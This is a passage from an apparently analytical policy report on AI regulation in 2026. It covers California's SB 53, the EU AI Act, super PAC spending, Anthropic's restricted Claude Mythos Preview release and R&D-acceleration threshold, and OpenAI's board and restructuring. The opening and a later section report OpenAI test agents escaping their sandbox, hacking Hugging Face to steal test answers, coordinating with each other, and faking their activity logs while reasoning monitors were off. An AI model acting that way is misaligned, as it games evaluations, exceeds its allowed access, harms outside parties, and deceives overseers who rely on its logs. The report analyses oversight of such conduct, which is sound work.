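An incident soon tested both laws. In June and July 2026, OpenAI agents in an internal cybersecurity test exploited a software flaw to get onto the internet. They hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models, to steal the answers to the test. Mission Local reports that about 1,200 agents found a message board and used it to communicate, and 700 joined the attack. Agents also faked parts of their activity logs.

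California's Office of Emergency Services said that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. Nobody had died or been injured, so only the clause on deception could have applied. That clause could also be read to require a report. It makes an exception for tests designed to provoke deception, but OpenAI had designed its test to measure hacking, so the exception may not cover agents that falsified their logs. However, the deception also had to show a materially higher risk of catastrophe, and the law doesn't explain how to measure that.

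Wiener thinks SB 1047 would have covered the hack, and he is probably right, because that bill's definition included models acting on their own in ways that raised the risk of catastrophe. The bill would also have required an audit. Instead, OpenAI chose to let two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, investigate. They agreed to look at only 18 days of activity and not to examine how well the company had responded. The Attorney General, Rob Bonta, has since opened his own investigation.

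European officials did no better at first. Gao reports that Brando Benifei, who led work on the AI Act in the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the hack from a company blog post. The Commission couldn't enforce the rules until 2 August, days after the news broke. Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the Commission's model evaluation unit had 36 staff.

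The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to more than 30 providers on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. TIC's en la Web's *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026) describes two sets of questions, one about the safety of the most advanced models and one about copyright and transparency. The second set was aimed especially at companies that had stayed out of voluntary talks or published no summary of their training data.

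On 11 September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said it was "high time" for providers to get their advanced models under control, and that the Commission could restrict or recall models in extreme cases. Cornelißen (2026) notes in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that the Commission had never before publicly raised a recall over particular incidents. In October, the Commission's vice-president Henna Virkkunen disclosed requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about their agents. The two companies had volunteered documents, but the AI Office found them insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report.

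Legal experts disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents. The Act exempts research and testing that a company does before putting a model on the market. But the duty to reduce systemic risks explicitly includes risks from a model's development, and the exemption wouldn't apply to a company whose model was already on the market. OpenAI and Anthropic had also signed the Code, which sets a five-day limit for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches.

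Even the Commission's mildest power, a request for information, could be useful here. The AI Office can use it to ask when OpenAI first noticed the problem and what it did next, two questions that METR and Redwood agreed not to investigate. OpenAI could be fined up to 3% of its turnover for a false answer.

### Have developers changed what they do?

Both laws have changed what companies publish. Anthropic released a framework written for SB 53 in December 2025, days before the law took effect, and xAI accepted the EU's safety chapter but not the others. Frameworks like these have effects beyond Europe or California because a company usually tests a model once, before releasing it everywhere. However, only the AI Office receives the answers companies give to its questions.

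It is harder to show that either law made a model safer. According to SB 53 itself, publishing frameworks was already an industry practice among the major developers, so most of them would probably have had one anyway, though perhaps not one they could be fined for breaking. Even Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly privacy committee that approved the bill, said in August 2026 that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

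Some changes affect only Europe. Meta's licence for its Llama 4 models, which handle images as well as text, gives no rights to people or companies based in the EU. The AI Act is probably not the main reason, since Meta had been arguing with European regulators about using personal data for training. But the licence shows that a developer that dislikes European rules can deny Europeans the use of a model while still offering it to everyone else.

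The clearest change has been in lobbying. In August 2026, after a hack, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). It said the law should "be amended to expand safeguards" (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). The hack explains this request better than the law itself does. A company that has just suffered an embarrassing failure also has reason to want its competitors under the same rules.

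### Federal attempts to override the states

Congress can pass laws that override state law, a power called pre-emption. A developer that loses a legislative fight in California can therefore try to persuade Congress to override the state law. SB 53 does not apply where federal law pre-empts it.

In 2025 House Republicans put a ten-year ban on state AI regulation into a budget bill, but the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1. That December President Trump tried to curb state laws without Congress. He ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws, and threatened to withhold some broadband money from states whose laws his officials considered too burdensome. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a campaign group, has contested every such move since then. It argues that neither a president nor an agency can cancel these laws, according to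 Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). EPIC is right about the president. An agency can sometimes override state law, but only with authority from Congress, which has given no agency general authority over AI.

In June 2026, Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, made a more serious proposal. Their 269-page draft would suspend state laws on AI development for three years. In return, frontier developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic would have to undergo audits twice a year, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). Unions and consumer groups opposed the draft, and House Democrats rejected it within hours. A safety group said it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year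 preemption of state laws* (2026).

For frontier models, though, the draft would have required twice-yearly audits, which go further than anything in SB 53 and would have restored something California had given up. Someone who cares mainly about catastrophic risks could reasonably have preferred the draft to the state law, while someone worried about state consumer protections could reasonably have hated it.

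*EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (Mills, 2026) reports that in September, Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner proposed a permanent AI Safety Board, with penalties of up to $250,000 per violation per day. At the top rate, the penalty for one continuing violation would exceed California's maximum on the fifth day.

### Federal rules or state rules

The case for a single federal law is strong in principle. A developer releases the same model in all fifty states, so fifty definitions of a safety incident would mean a lot of legal work for no extra safety. Small companies would find this hardest. The federal government also has the intelligence agencies and weapons laboratories that know most about cyberattacks and pathogens, and California has no equivalent. Ro Khanna and Zoe Lofgren, two of the members of Congress who opposed SB 1047, told Mission Local they didn't regret their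 opposition, and Khanna said federal regulation would be better.

The case for state action is that Congress hasn't acted and that a state law can provide evidence for a later federal one. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) defends SB 53 on these grounds, but calls for California to get more information about serious incidents and improve its ability to evaluate models. Three people who worked on the report have since changed jobs, one to Anthropic, one to OpenAI and one to the Office of Emergency Services.

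The complaint about a patchwork of state laws is also weaker for frontier models than for AI in general. Only three states have passed laws on frontier models, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), and New York and Illinois modeled theirs on California's. The laws still differ, for example in New York's 72-hour deadline for reporting an incident, but a company can satisfy all three by meeting the strictest. California's SB 53 also lets the state accept a report made under an equivalent federal rule, so a developer wouldn't have to file twice.

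A federal law at least as strict as SB 53 would therefore be better than a growing number of state laws, but a ban on state laws with nothing to replace them would not be, because it would remove the only American rules that require frontier developers to report safety incidents. If Congress suspends the state laws first and promises federal rules later, developers lose their main reason to help pass those rules.

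### Campaign spending in 2026

The AI industry also tried to influence who would write those federal rules, mainly through Leading the Future, a network of super PACs, which are committees that can spend unlimited money on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future wants one federal law in place of state ones. Its largest donors include the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and his wife Anna, according to *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026). The main network on the other side, Public First, supports stronger safety rules and received $20 million from Anthropic.

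The two networks fought hardest over Alex Bores, the New York assemblyman who wrote the state's frontier AI law and was running for Congress in a Democratic primary in Manhattan. They spent $50.7 million on primaries, including $21.3 million for or against Bores, according to an Intercept analysis that Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) summarises. He lost in June. Other state legislators may have taken this as a warning about what could happen if they regulate AI, though nobody can say how many votes the money changed. Bores said the spending had drawn attention to the issue.

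Leading the Future was more cautious in the general election, on which it had spent only $7.4 million by 26 October. It still had $34 million in cash. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) links the change of tactics to a backlash against AI in both parties.

The industry did badly in close races. Most Republicans backed by AI super PACs lost, including the super PACs' biggest bet of the general election, in South Carolina (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) counts the cryptocurrency and AI industries together and reports that their side lost nine of the first twelve competitive races called. The industries could still advertise a long list of winners because they had also backed candidates in safe seats (White, 2026, *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*).

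Groups that wanted tighter rules did much better. Gage reports that all eleven candidates targeted by two of them, Tomorrow Together and Guardrails Alliance, lost. She also found that groups critical of the industry outspent it, $44.4 million to $27.9 million. That comparison may be misleading. The Intercept found that Leading the Future had sent more than $30 million through new Delaware companies, and the official totals may not include all of it.

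These results are weak evidence that campaign money changed the outcome for either side. Democrats won both houses of Congress, so a group that mostly backed Republicans in close races was likely to lose whatever it said about AI, and groups that opposed those Republicans were likely to win.

The votes on local data centres are better evidence of what people think, because no candidate's party was on the ballot. Voters went against the industry in 40 of 41. In an NBC exit poll, 56% of voters said that AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their choice. But someone angry about a data centre's effect on electricity bills may have no view on incident reports or audits. The new Congress has a clear reason to act on AI, but much less guidance from voters on whether to include a stronger version of SB 53.

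## Anthropic's restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview

Neither the EU nor California requires developers to get permission before releasing a model, so the developer decides whether to release it, when and to whom. On 7 April 2026, less than six weeks after refusing the Pentagon's terms, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it didn't plan to make the model generally available.

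OpenAI set the precedent in 2019, when it released its text generator GPT-2 in stages over nearly nine months because it feared misuse. In *Claude Mythos*, the commentator Mowshowitz considers that fear reasonable for its time, though GPT-2 was harmless. He thinks open access to Mythos Preview, however, would have exposed unknown flaws in almost all the world's software to attackers.

### What the model could do and who could use it

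Mythos Preview is a general-purpose model, but its skill at programming makes it very good at breaking into software. In a few weeks of testing, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), it found thousands of serious flaws that the software's developers didn't know about, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One, in the security-focused operating system OpenBSD, was 27 years old and let an attacker crash any machine running the system by connecting to it. Another went undetected for 16 years in the video software FFmpeg, although automated tests had run the faulty line five million times. In Linux, which runs most servers, the model combined several flaws to turn an ordinary user's access into complete control of a machine.

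The British government's AI Security Institute ran its own tests and reported the results in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. The model solved 73% of expert-level hacking exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025. It was also the first to take over a simulated company network called The Last Ones, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. The attack has 32 steps and would take a person about 20 hours. But the network had no active defenders, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms, so the institute couldn't tell from these tests whether the model could break into a well-defended system.

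Anthropic gave the model to eleven launch partners, including Apple, Microsoft, Google, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. They could use it to find and fix weaknesses in their own systems and in open-source software. Anthropic offered up to $100 million of free use, after which participants would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. It also gave $4 million to open-source security groups.

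Anthropic said it restricted the release to give defenders a head start before other developers produced similar models. It aimed to let all its customers use models this capable once it could detect and block the models' most dangerous output.

By June Anthropic had released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which it said at launch are the same underlying model. Fable is the version for general use, with safeguards that block some requests. The government's export-control order that month took both offline for a time, so a developer doesn't have full control over release. In October Anthropic opened a three-tier access programme through which security professionals can apply to use its most capable models with fewer blocks. Most of its release decisions now concern which customers may use a model without the full safeguards.

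### How a delay helps

Holding a model back gives defenders time to repair software, but this helps only if they use that time and attackers don't get an equally good model first.

Suppose defenders have the model for *H* weeks before attackers have one as good. A flaw does no harm if defenders can find it, write a patch and get users to install the patch in less than *H* weeks. This might take less than a month for a web browser that updates itself. A hospital scanner whose maker has gone out of business may never get a patch. Patches can even leave users who are slow to install them worse off, because attackers can find the flaw by comparing the old and new versions of a program.

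AISI's tests roughly indicate *H*. In November 2025 the institute estimated that models' hacking abilities were doubling every eight months, and in February 2026 it shortened the estimate to 4.7 months, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*. At the February rate, a developer with half the leader's ability would reach the leader's present level in less than five months. AISI then found that Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had "substantially exceeded" the faster trend.

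So by 13 May, 36 days after Anthropic's announcement, OpenAI had a model in roughly the same class, though it hadn't caught up completely. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview solved The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and a second network, Cooling Tower, which no model had solved before, in 3 of 10. The new version outperformed GPT-5.5. Many partners had also been using Mythos Preview for several weeks before the announcement, so their head start over OpenAI was perhaps two months, or somewhat more if it is measured until OpenAI fully matches Mythos Preview.

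The head start over attackers may have been longer because OpenAI can also restrict its models. That head start ends when someone offers the same abilities without effective safeguards, for example by publishing a model's weights. Anthropic's security researchers have since written about GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese developer Zhipu, in a post on the company's *Frontier Red Team* page about "the spread of advanced cyber capabilities".

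There is less evidence about what defenders did with the time. The flaws described above in OpenBSD, FFmpeg and Linux all had patches by the day of the announcement. For many others, Anthropic published only a cryptographic hash, which lets it prove later that it knew about a flaw without revealing it now. Those flaws were presumably still unpatched. Anthropic promised to report within 90 days, by 6 July, on what it had learned and which fixes it could disclose. It has also launched a service that looks for flaws in open-source projects whose maintainers ask for it.

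Finding thousands of vulnerabilities doesn't protect users until they install the patches. The most useful figure would be how many patches users had installed before attackers got a comparable model, which can't be worked out from the number of discoveries or a few famous fixes. Faster discovery may also just move the delay to maintainers, many of them volunteers, who have to check each report and write the patch. Anthropic's donations were meant to help with this, but they came to only $4 million, compared with $100 million of free model use for finding vulnerabilities.

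### What a safety framework adds

A developer that decides each release separately will often do so when a rival has just launched something and its own staff want to ship. A safety framework is supposed to settle part of the decision beforehand. Anthropic's framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, dates from September 2023. When Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, it explained that the original rules required stricter safeguards against misuse and theft for a model that could help someone make a biological weapon (Anthropic, 2026).

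This worked in at least one case. Anthropic developed classifiers, programs that screen users' requests and the model's answers, to meet its own standard for chemical and biological risks. It put the full set of safeguards into effect in May 2025.

The thresholds were harder to apply than Anthropic expected. Its models eventually passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that they were safe, but the results didn't show that they were dangerous either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. Some of the later safeguards also looked impossible for one company to achieve alone. The think tank RAND had described the highest level of security for model weights, meant to stop the most capable state hackers, as "currently not possible".

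Version 3.0 therefore separated what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic wrote of the industry recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Some of them had been Anthropic's own commitments in the old policy, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the Centre for the Governance of AI. The company still commits to keeping at least its existing level of protection for models that reach its chemical and biological thresholds. It also began publishing a roadmap of non-binding safety goals, which it grades in public.

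Critics thought Anthropic had dropped the part of its policy that mattered. TechTrenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* argues that the only commitment that truly bound the company was its 2023 promise to pause development if its models outpaced its safety measures. The employee who led the rewrite responds to this sort of complaint in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He writes that Anthropic could always revise the policy, but accepts that it was easy to think the company had bound itself permanently and that Anthropic was responsible for that impression. He is right that the text allowed revisions, but outsiders had good reason to rely on the promise and will be slower to rely on Anthropic's next one.

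The policy doesn't seem to explain why Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview. In its announcement, Anthropic justified the decision by the danger of cyberattacks and didn't mention the policy. According to GovAI, the policy's thresholds concern chemical and biological weapons, sabotage and automated research. Five days before the announcement, Anthropic (2026) had clarified that it could pause development whenever it thought fit, even if the policy didn't require it. Anthropic used its discretion to be more cautious than its rules required, but the same discretion would have let it sell the model.

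Outside reviewers can limit that discretion a little. Since April 2026, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which appoints some of Anthropic's directors, can request an external review of the company's risk reports and has to approve the reviewers. The reviewers can criticise a decision to release a model but can't overrule it.

### The threshold for AI-accelerated progress

*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes two ways to meet the policy's threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. The first is for a single model to be able to replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The second is for the company to "observe or expect" two years' worth of progress in one year. In that case, AI must also plausibly account for a substantial part of the increase, and the trend must seem likely to bring even greater acceleration.

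Anthropic's public position changed quickly in the autumn of 2026, while it was preparing to sell shares on the stock market.

| Date | Document | Anthropic's position |
|---|---|---|
| August | Risk report | Leading indicators pointed to acceleration by less than a factor of two |
| 26 October | Share prospectus | It might notice a significant acceleration only after it had happened |
| 2 November | First amendment | This had already happened once, and it "may imminently meet" the threshold |
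| 9 November | System card for Claude Mythos 5.2 | That model hadn't met the threshold, though this was uncertain |
| 10 November | Second amendment | It had met the threshold, based on expected future models and its overall rate of progress |

The last two entries are compatible, because one concerns a single model and the other the company's whole research programme. It also makes sense to take expectations into account, because benchmark scores come from models that already exist, and a company that waited for the scores would apply its safeguards too late. But Anthropic didn't say which future models it had in mind or how much acceleration it expected from them, so outsiders can't check its forecast.

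Meeting the threshold didn't oblige Anthropic to stop training or releasing models. The plans Zinner describes for this point are mostly to monitor its own work more closely. Anthropic intends to record all critical development activity and use AI to search the records for suspicious behaviour by staff or models. It also plans to do security research, check its models' alignment systematically, and attack its own safeguards, aiming to find more weaknesses than outsiders do in its bounty programmes. It finished an early version of this last task on 6 October, nearly three months ahead of schedule, according to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*. That version covered only the classifiers that guard against biological weapons.

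On 10 November Anthropic wrote that it was "evaluating the implications" but announced no new restriction. Twenty days later it paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, announced the pause in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* and argued that the size of AI's risks depends on developers' choices, including whether they are willing to hold a model back.

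The pause went further than the policy's plans, but it is poorly matched to this threshold. The danger comes from Anthropic using AI in its own research, which a model can speed up even if no customer uses it. A limit on internal use or on training would address the risk more directly. It would also put Anthropic at a greater disadvantage, since its rivals could continue using their models to build better ones.

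### METR's assessment

Anthropic let METR, which evaluates AI models, examine its internal data before the November statement. Over eleven weeks, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff studied benchmark scores, computing use and staff numbers, and held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

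METR estimated that Anthropic's scores on an index of benchmarks had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. On a simple reading, that is 0.72 of the extra 0.9, so AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old rate. The policy doesn't require AI to account for the whole doubling, so a share this large would easily qualify as substantial.

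*Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR confidently ruled out growth in training compute as the cause. METR was less sure that the finding extended beyond well-specified tasks, which a computer can grade, to the messier work that makes up much of research. Anthropic may also have understated its earlier progress, which would make the recent rise look steeper than it was.

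Readers can check only part of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, because that evidence could help other developers move faster. This is a real difficulty, since proof that a method speeds up research may also show rivals how to copy it. But Anthropic also benefits when critics can't examine its evidence. Government officials could read the full version without publishing it, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, wants Congress to subpoena it.

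METR also compared the public version of the August risk report with a private one and concluded that the public version understated the acceleration. Figures in the private report implied a factor of 1.97, and Anthropic wrote there that it seemed "plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall" (quoted in Brinsa, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, 2026). In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that its July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that the company had already crossed the threshold by then.

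Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking that Anthropic hadn't crossed the threshold by mid-July. Mowshowitz quotes Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but wasn't part of the investigation, as thinking the company had already crossed it. She was judging later evidence, having read METR's assessment of Anthropic's progress as of October alongside the policy. With so much uncertainty, nobody can tell 1.97 from 2, so the company's judgement decides when the rule applies. METR's access made that judgement much easier to challenge, and five days after METR published, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold.

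### Arguments about holding back alone

Supporters of restraint hope that others will copy it. Anthropic credits its 2023 policy with encouraging OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt similar frameworks within months, and governments later began to require them. But a rival loses much more by withholding its best model than by adopting a framework, and Anthropic itself stopped promising to meet the most demanding standards even if its rivals do not.

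The main objection is that a cautious developer gives its rivals the lead. Anthropic makes this argument in its own policy, which says that if responsible developers paused alone, those with the weakest protections would set the pace and the responsible ones could no longer do safety research on the best models. But restricting a release sets a developer back much less than pausing development. Anthropic kept improving Mythos Preview while it was off the market and was still ahead of GPT-5.5 in May. It did give up sales, and that loss matters more the longer a restriction lasts, because sales revenue pays for the computing power that future models need.

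Restricted access also favours those who already have power. Most of the named partners were among the world's largest companies, and two of them, Amazon and Google, rent computing power to Anthropic. A small bank had to wait for a tool that JPMorganChase already had. Anthropic can reply that a fix to shared software, such as Linux or a web browser, protects everyone who installs it, but this doesn't help a hospital whose own custom system nobody has checked. The programme that opened in October lets more people apply, though Anthropic still decides who qualifies. The company has suggested that an independent body might eventually run this sort of work, which would be fairer if that body also chose who got access.

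Others suspect Anthropic of marketing, since a company that calls its product too dangerous to sell also advertises how good it is. In *Mythos or mirage*, a post for Airbus's cybersecurity business, Jowers (2026) urged security teams to look past the marketing to the operational burdens the model would bring. The suspicion gives little reason to doubt the danger of Mythos Preview, because AISI ran its own tests of the model and the maintainers of OpenBSD, FFmpeg and Linux patched real flaws. It deserves more weight when the evidence is private, as with the forecasts behind the November threshold, which Anthropic announced to prospective investors in a share prospectus.

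## OpenAI's board, staff, investors and state attorneys general

Anthropic's own managers decided to hold back Mythos Preview. OpenAI's founders wanted a board that had no duty to investors and could impose such a decision on managers who disagreed. In November 2023 that board used its strongest power and dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, but five days later it agreed to take him back.

### The original structure

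OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit whose mission was to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity. Donations couldn't pay for the computing it needed, so in 2019 it created a company in which investors and staff could hold a stake. The non-profit's board controlled the company and owed its duty to the mission. The first investors could earn at most 100 times what they had put in, and anything above the caps belonged to the non-profit. The board would also decide when OpenAI had built AGI, which Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's technology didn't cover.

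By November 2023 the board had six members. Altman, the company's president Greg Brockman and its chief scientist Ilya Sutskever worked at OpenAI, while Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner did not. Any four members could dismiss the chief executive. Microsoft had promised about $13 billion but had no vote on the board.

### Five days in November 2023

On Friday 17 November, Sutskever and the three outsiders voted to dismiss Altman and remove Brockman as chair. They announced that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with them, but gave no examples. Microsoft learned of the decision only minutes before the public did. Brockman resigned that evening.

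Investors and executives spent the weekend pressing the board to reverse its decision. On Sunday night the board instead hired Emmett Shear, a former head of the streaming site Twitch, as interim chief executive. Within hours Satya Nadella said that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI research team at Microsoft. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees then signed a letter threatening to follow them there unless the board resigned. Sutskever, who had voted for the dismissal, signed it too. Late on Tuesday OpenAI announced that Altman would return under a new board, with D'Angelo the only member kept from the old one.

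| Who | What they held | What they could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Four directors | Legal control of the non-profit and the company | Dismiss the chief executive and appoint another |
| Staff | The skills to build and run the models | Leave together |
| Microsoft | OpenAI's cloud computing, a licence to its technology and, reportedly, much of its promised investment still unpaid | Hire the staff and let them carry on |
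| Investors led by Thrive Capital | A planned purchase of employees' shares, valuing OpenAI at about $86 billion | Withdraw the offer |

The directors had the legal authority to dismiss Altman and were willing to use it, but they couldn't run OpenAI without people and computing power that others controlled. Microsoft's offer made the staff's threat to leave much stronger, because Microsoft could supply what 700 people would otherwise have had to find: new jobs, a great many chips and the right to use what they had built at OpenAI.

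If the directors had held firm, much the same people would probably have built much the same models at Microsoft, where no non-profit board could stop them. According to the staff's letter, the board had told executives that letting the company be destroyed "would be consistent with the mission". That could be true of a charity whose company had become dangerous, but here the charity would have lost its influence over the work without stopping it.

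Staff also had money at stake, because the share sale was unlikely to go ahead if the company collapsed. Many were loyal to Altman or angry at the board's silence too, and nobody can say how much each motive mattered.

The directors weakened their own position. A law firm's review, finished in March 2024, found that they had acted within their authority and in good faith, but in a hurry, without warning important partners or giving Altman a chance to respond. If they had published their evidence, some employees would probably have stayed, but Microsoft and the investors would still have had the same reasons to want Altman back.

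### What the attorneys general could block

The dismissal and return set off OpenAI's effort to restructure, according to Audacy's *OpenAI may move forward with new business structure, partnership with Microsoft*. In December 2024 OpenAI proposed that a public benefit corporation run the business by itself. The non-profit would become a separate charity working on health, education and science. Investors wanted the change made quickly. SoftBank's terms allowed a $40 billion funding round to shrink to $20 billion if OpenAI hadn't restructured by the end of 2025.

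A charity has no shareholders who can sue when its directors sell its assets too cheaply or use them for other purposes, so state law gives that job to the attorney general. OpenAI is incorporated in Delaware, where the attorney general represents a charity's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity" (Delaware Department of Justice, *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization*, 2025). California's attorney general supervises charitable assets held in the state, including those of non-profits incorporated elsewhere. Either official could have asked a court to stop the restructuring, and even an unsuccessful lawsuit might have lasted beyond SoftBank's deadline.

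The two attorneys general, Kathy Jennings of Delaware and Rob Bonta of California, therefore had a strong bargaining position. In September 2025 they also used it to raise concerns about chatbots' conversations with children, writing to OpenAI's board and pointing out that the restructuring was subject to their review (Singer, Stempson and colleagues, 2025).

Outsiders could try to influence OpenAI through the same two officials. A coalition called Not For Private Gain wrote letters urging them to block the plan. Page Hedley, a former OpenAI employee, helped to organise it, according to Obsolete's *The End of OpenAI's Nonprofit Era*. In May 2025 OpenAI agreed to leave the non-profit in control, which Jennings attributes to prompting from her and Bonta. OpenAI completed the restructuring on 28 October 2025, and Bonta told Fortune (2025) that he would not oppose it in court. The non-profit,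 now the OpenAI Foundation, received shares worth about $130 billion, or 26% of the company. Microsoft's stake was 27%, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk Lawyer Vows Legal Fight to Unwind OpenAI Restructuring* (2025).

OpenAI could also bargain with its presence in California. Altman reportedly assured Bonta that the company would stay in the state and grow there (Asianet Newsable, relaying The Wall Street Journal). That promise comes first in the agreement with California, before anything about safety.

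### The conditions and how to enforce them

The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) contains the main conditions, and Delaware obtained nearly the same ones. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) is the source for many of the gaps listed in the table.

| Condition | Gap |
|---|---|
| On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' returns | OpenAI hasn't published what it counts as a safety or security issue |
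| The foundation's Safety and Security Committee can halt a release, even of a model that passes OpenAI's own risk thresholds | The contract that gives the committee its right of approval isn't public |
| The committee's chair may not sit on the company's board | Only one other foundation director has to stay off it |
| Only the foundation can appoint the company's directors | Shareholders can remove them by a two-thirds vote |
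| The foundation must give California 21 days' notice before agreeing to a change of control or mission | Notice gives the state time to sue but no veto |

Shareholders can remove an OpenAI director by a two-thirds majority, and Microsoft's shares could decide the vote. If votes follow the stakes of October 2025, shareholders other than the OpenAI Foundation hold 74% of the votes with Microsoft and 47% without it. Microsoft can therefore protect a director whom other investors want to remove, or join most of them to force that director out. Shareholders can remove at most a third of the board in twelve months, and the foundation chooses the replacements. Investors therefore can't install their own directors, but directors who want to stay have a reason to keep investors happy.

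Bonta can take a dispute over the agreement to the Superior Court in San Francisco, and OpenAI can't end the agreement without his consent. The company's senior staff must be available to meet his office every quarter. He can also hire experts at the foundation's expense to examine any deal that requires notice. The agreement sets no fines, so he would probably ask a judge to order OpenAI to comply. Both attorneys general also keep their ordinary powers over charities, which should let them sue the foundation's directors for allowing a dangerous release for commercial reasons.

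Such a case would be hard to win. OpenAI could argue that a quick release served the mission, because a less careful developer would otherwise take the lead. A judge would have to decide whether the directors believed this or were thinking about revenue. The product would also launch long before the case ended, unless the judge blocked the release in the meantime.

### The first year under the conditions

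The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, a professor of machine learning, testified in May 2026 that it had formally asked for two delays to models and met no resistance, and that its requests for more data had delayed others. The testimony quoted in Not For Private Gain (2026) doesn't date these delays, and the committee already had authority over safety before the restructuring. Some of the delays may therefore show that the attorneys general preserved a working check rather than created one.

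The Hugging Face hack was a harder test of the committee's oversight. On 27 June 2026, OpenAI staff linked suspicious activity to the cybersecurity test but advised that there was no need to stop it. Agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, and the company resumed testing three days later. It wasn't running its monitors of models' reasoning on these tests. Outsiders don't know whether anyone told the committee about the earlier warning signs. OpenAI says the committee is overseeing the review of the incident, according to Fox Business' *GOP AGs warn OpenAI's Altman to preserve records*. The committee has authority over development as well as release, but it can act only if it hears about a problem in time.

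In September 2026, Not For Private Gain, a coalition that had opposed OpenAI's restructuring, checked whether OpenAI was meeting 20 conditions. The coalition judged that OpenAI was meeting five and presumed that it was meeting eight more, for which there was little public evidence either way. It had doubts about another five, and two weren't yet due. This is a fairly generous assessment from an opponent. The coalition's most worrying finding is that the foundation had no publicly known staff for overseeing the company, which leaves the work to part-time directors. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the foundation was a "grantmaking organization" and that the company was the part of OpenAI that ensures safety.

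At that point Kolter was still the only director on the foundation's board who did not also sit on the company's board. The OpenAI Foundation has since appointed Paul Christiano, a prominent AI alignment researcher. He would meet the condition for a second such director if he stays off the company's board.

### Suits under consumer law

Other states have no authority over OpenAI's charitable assets, but any state can enforce its consumer-protection law against a company that sells there. Florida sued on 1 June 2026, and the Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) names Altman personally as well as the foundation and the company. It has ten counts, including deceptive trade practices and negligence, and seeks up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land (2026).

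On 14 October, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI. They allege that ChatGPT has given dangerous medical advice, fed delusions and encouraged suicide and violence while OpenAI told the public it was safe. They also accuse the company of creating rogue agents. OpenAI replies that it has built strong protections for young users and wants rules that cover the whole industry. All the allegations may predate the version of ChatGPT for teenagers that OpenAI introduced in August, according to Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026).

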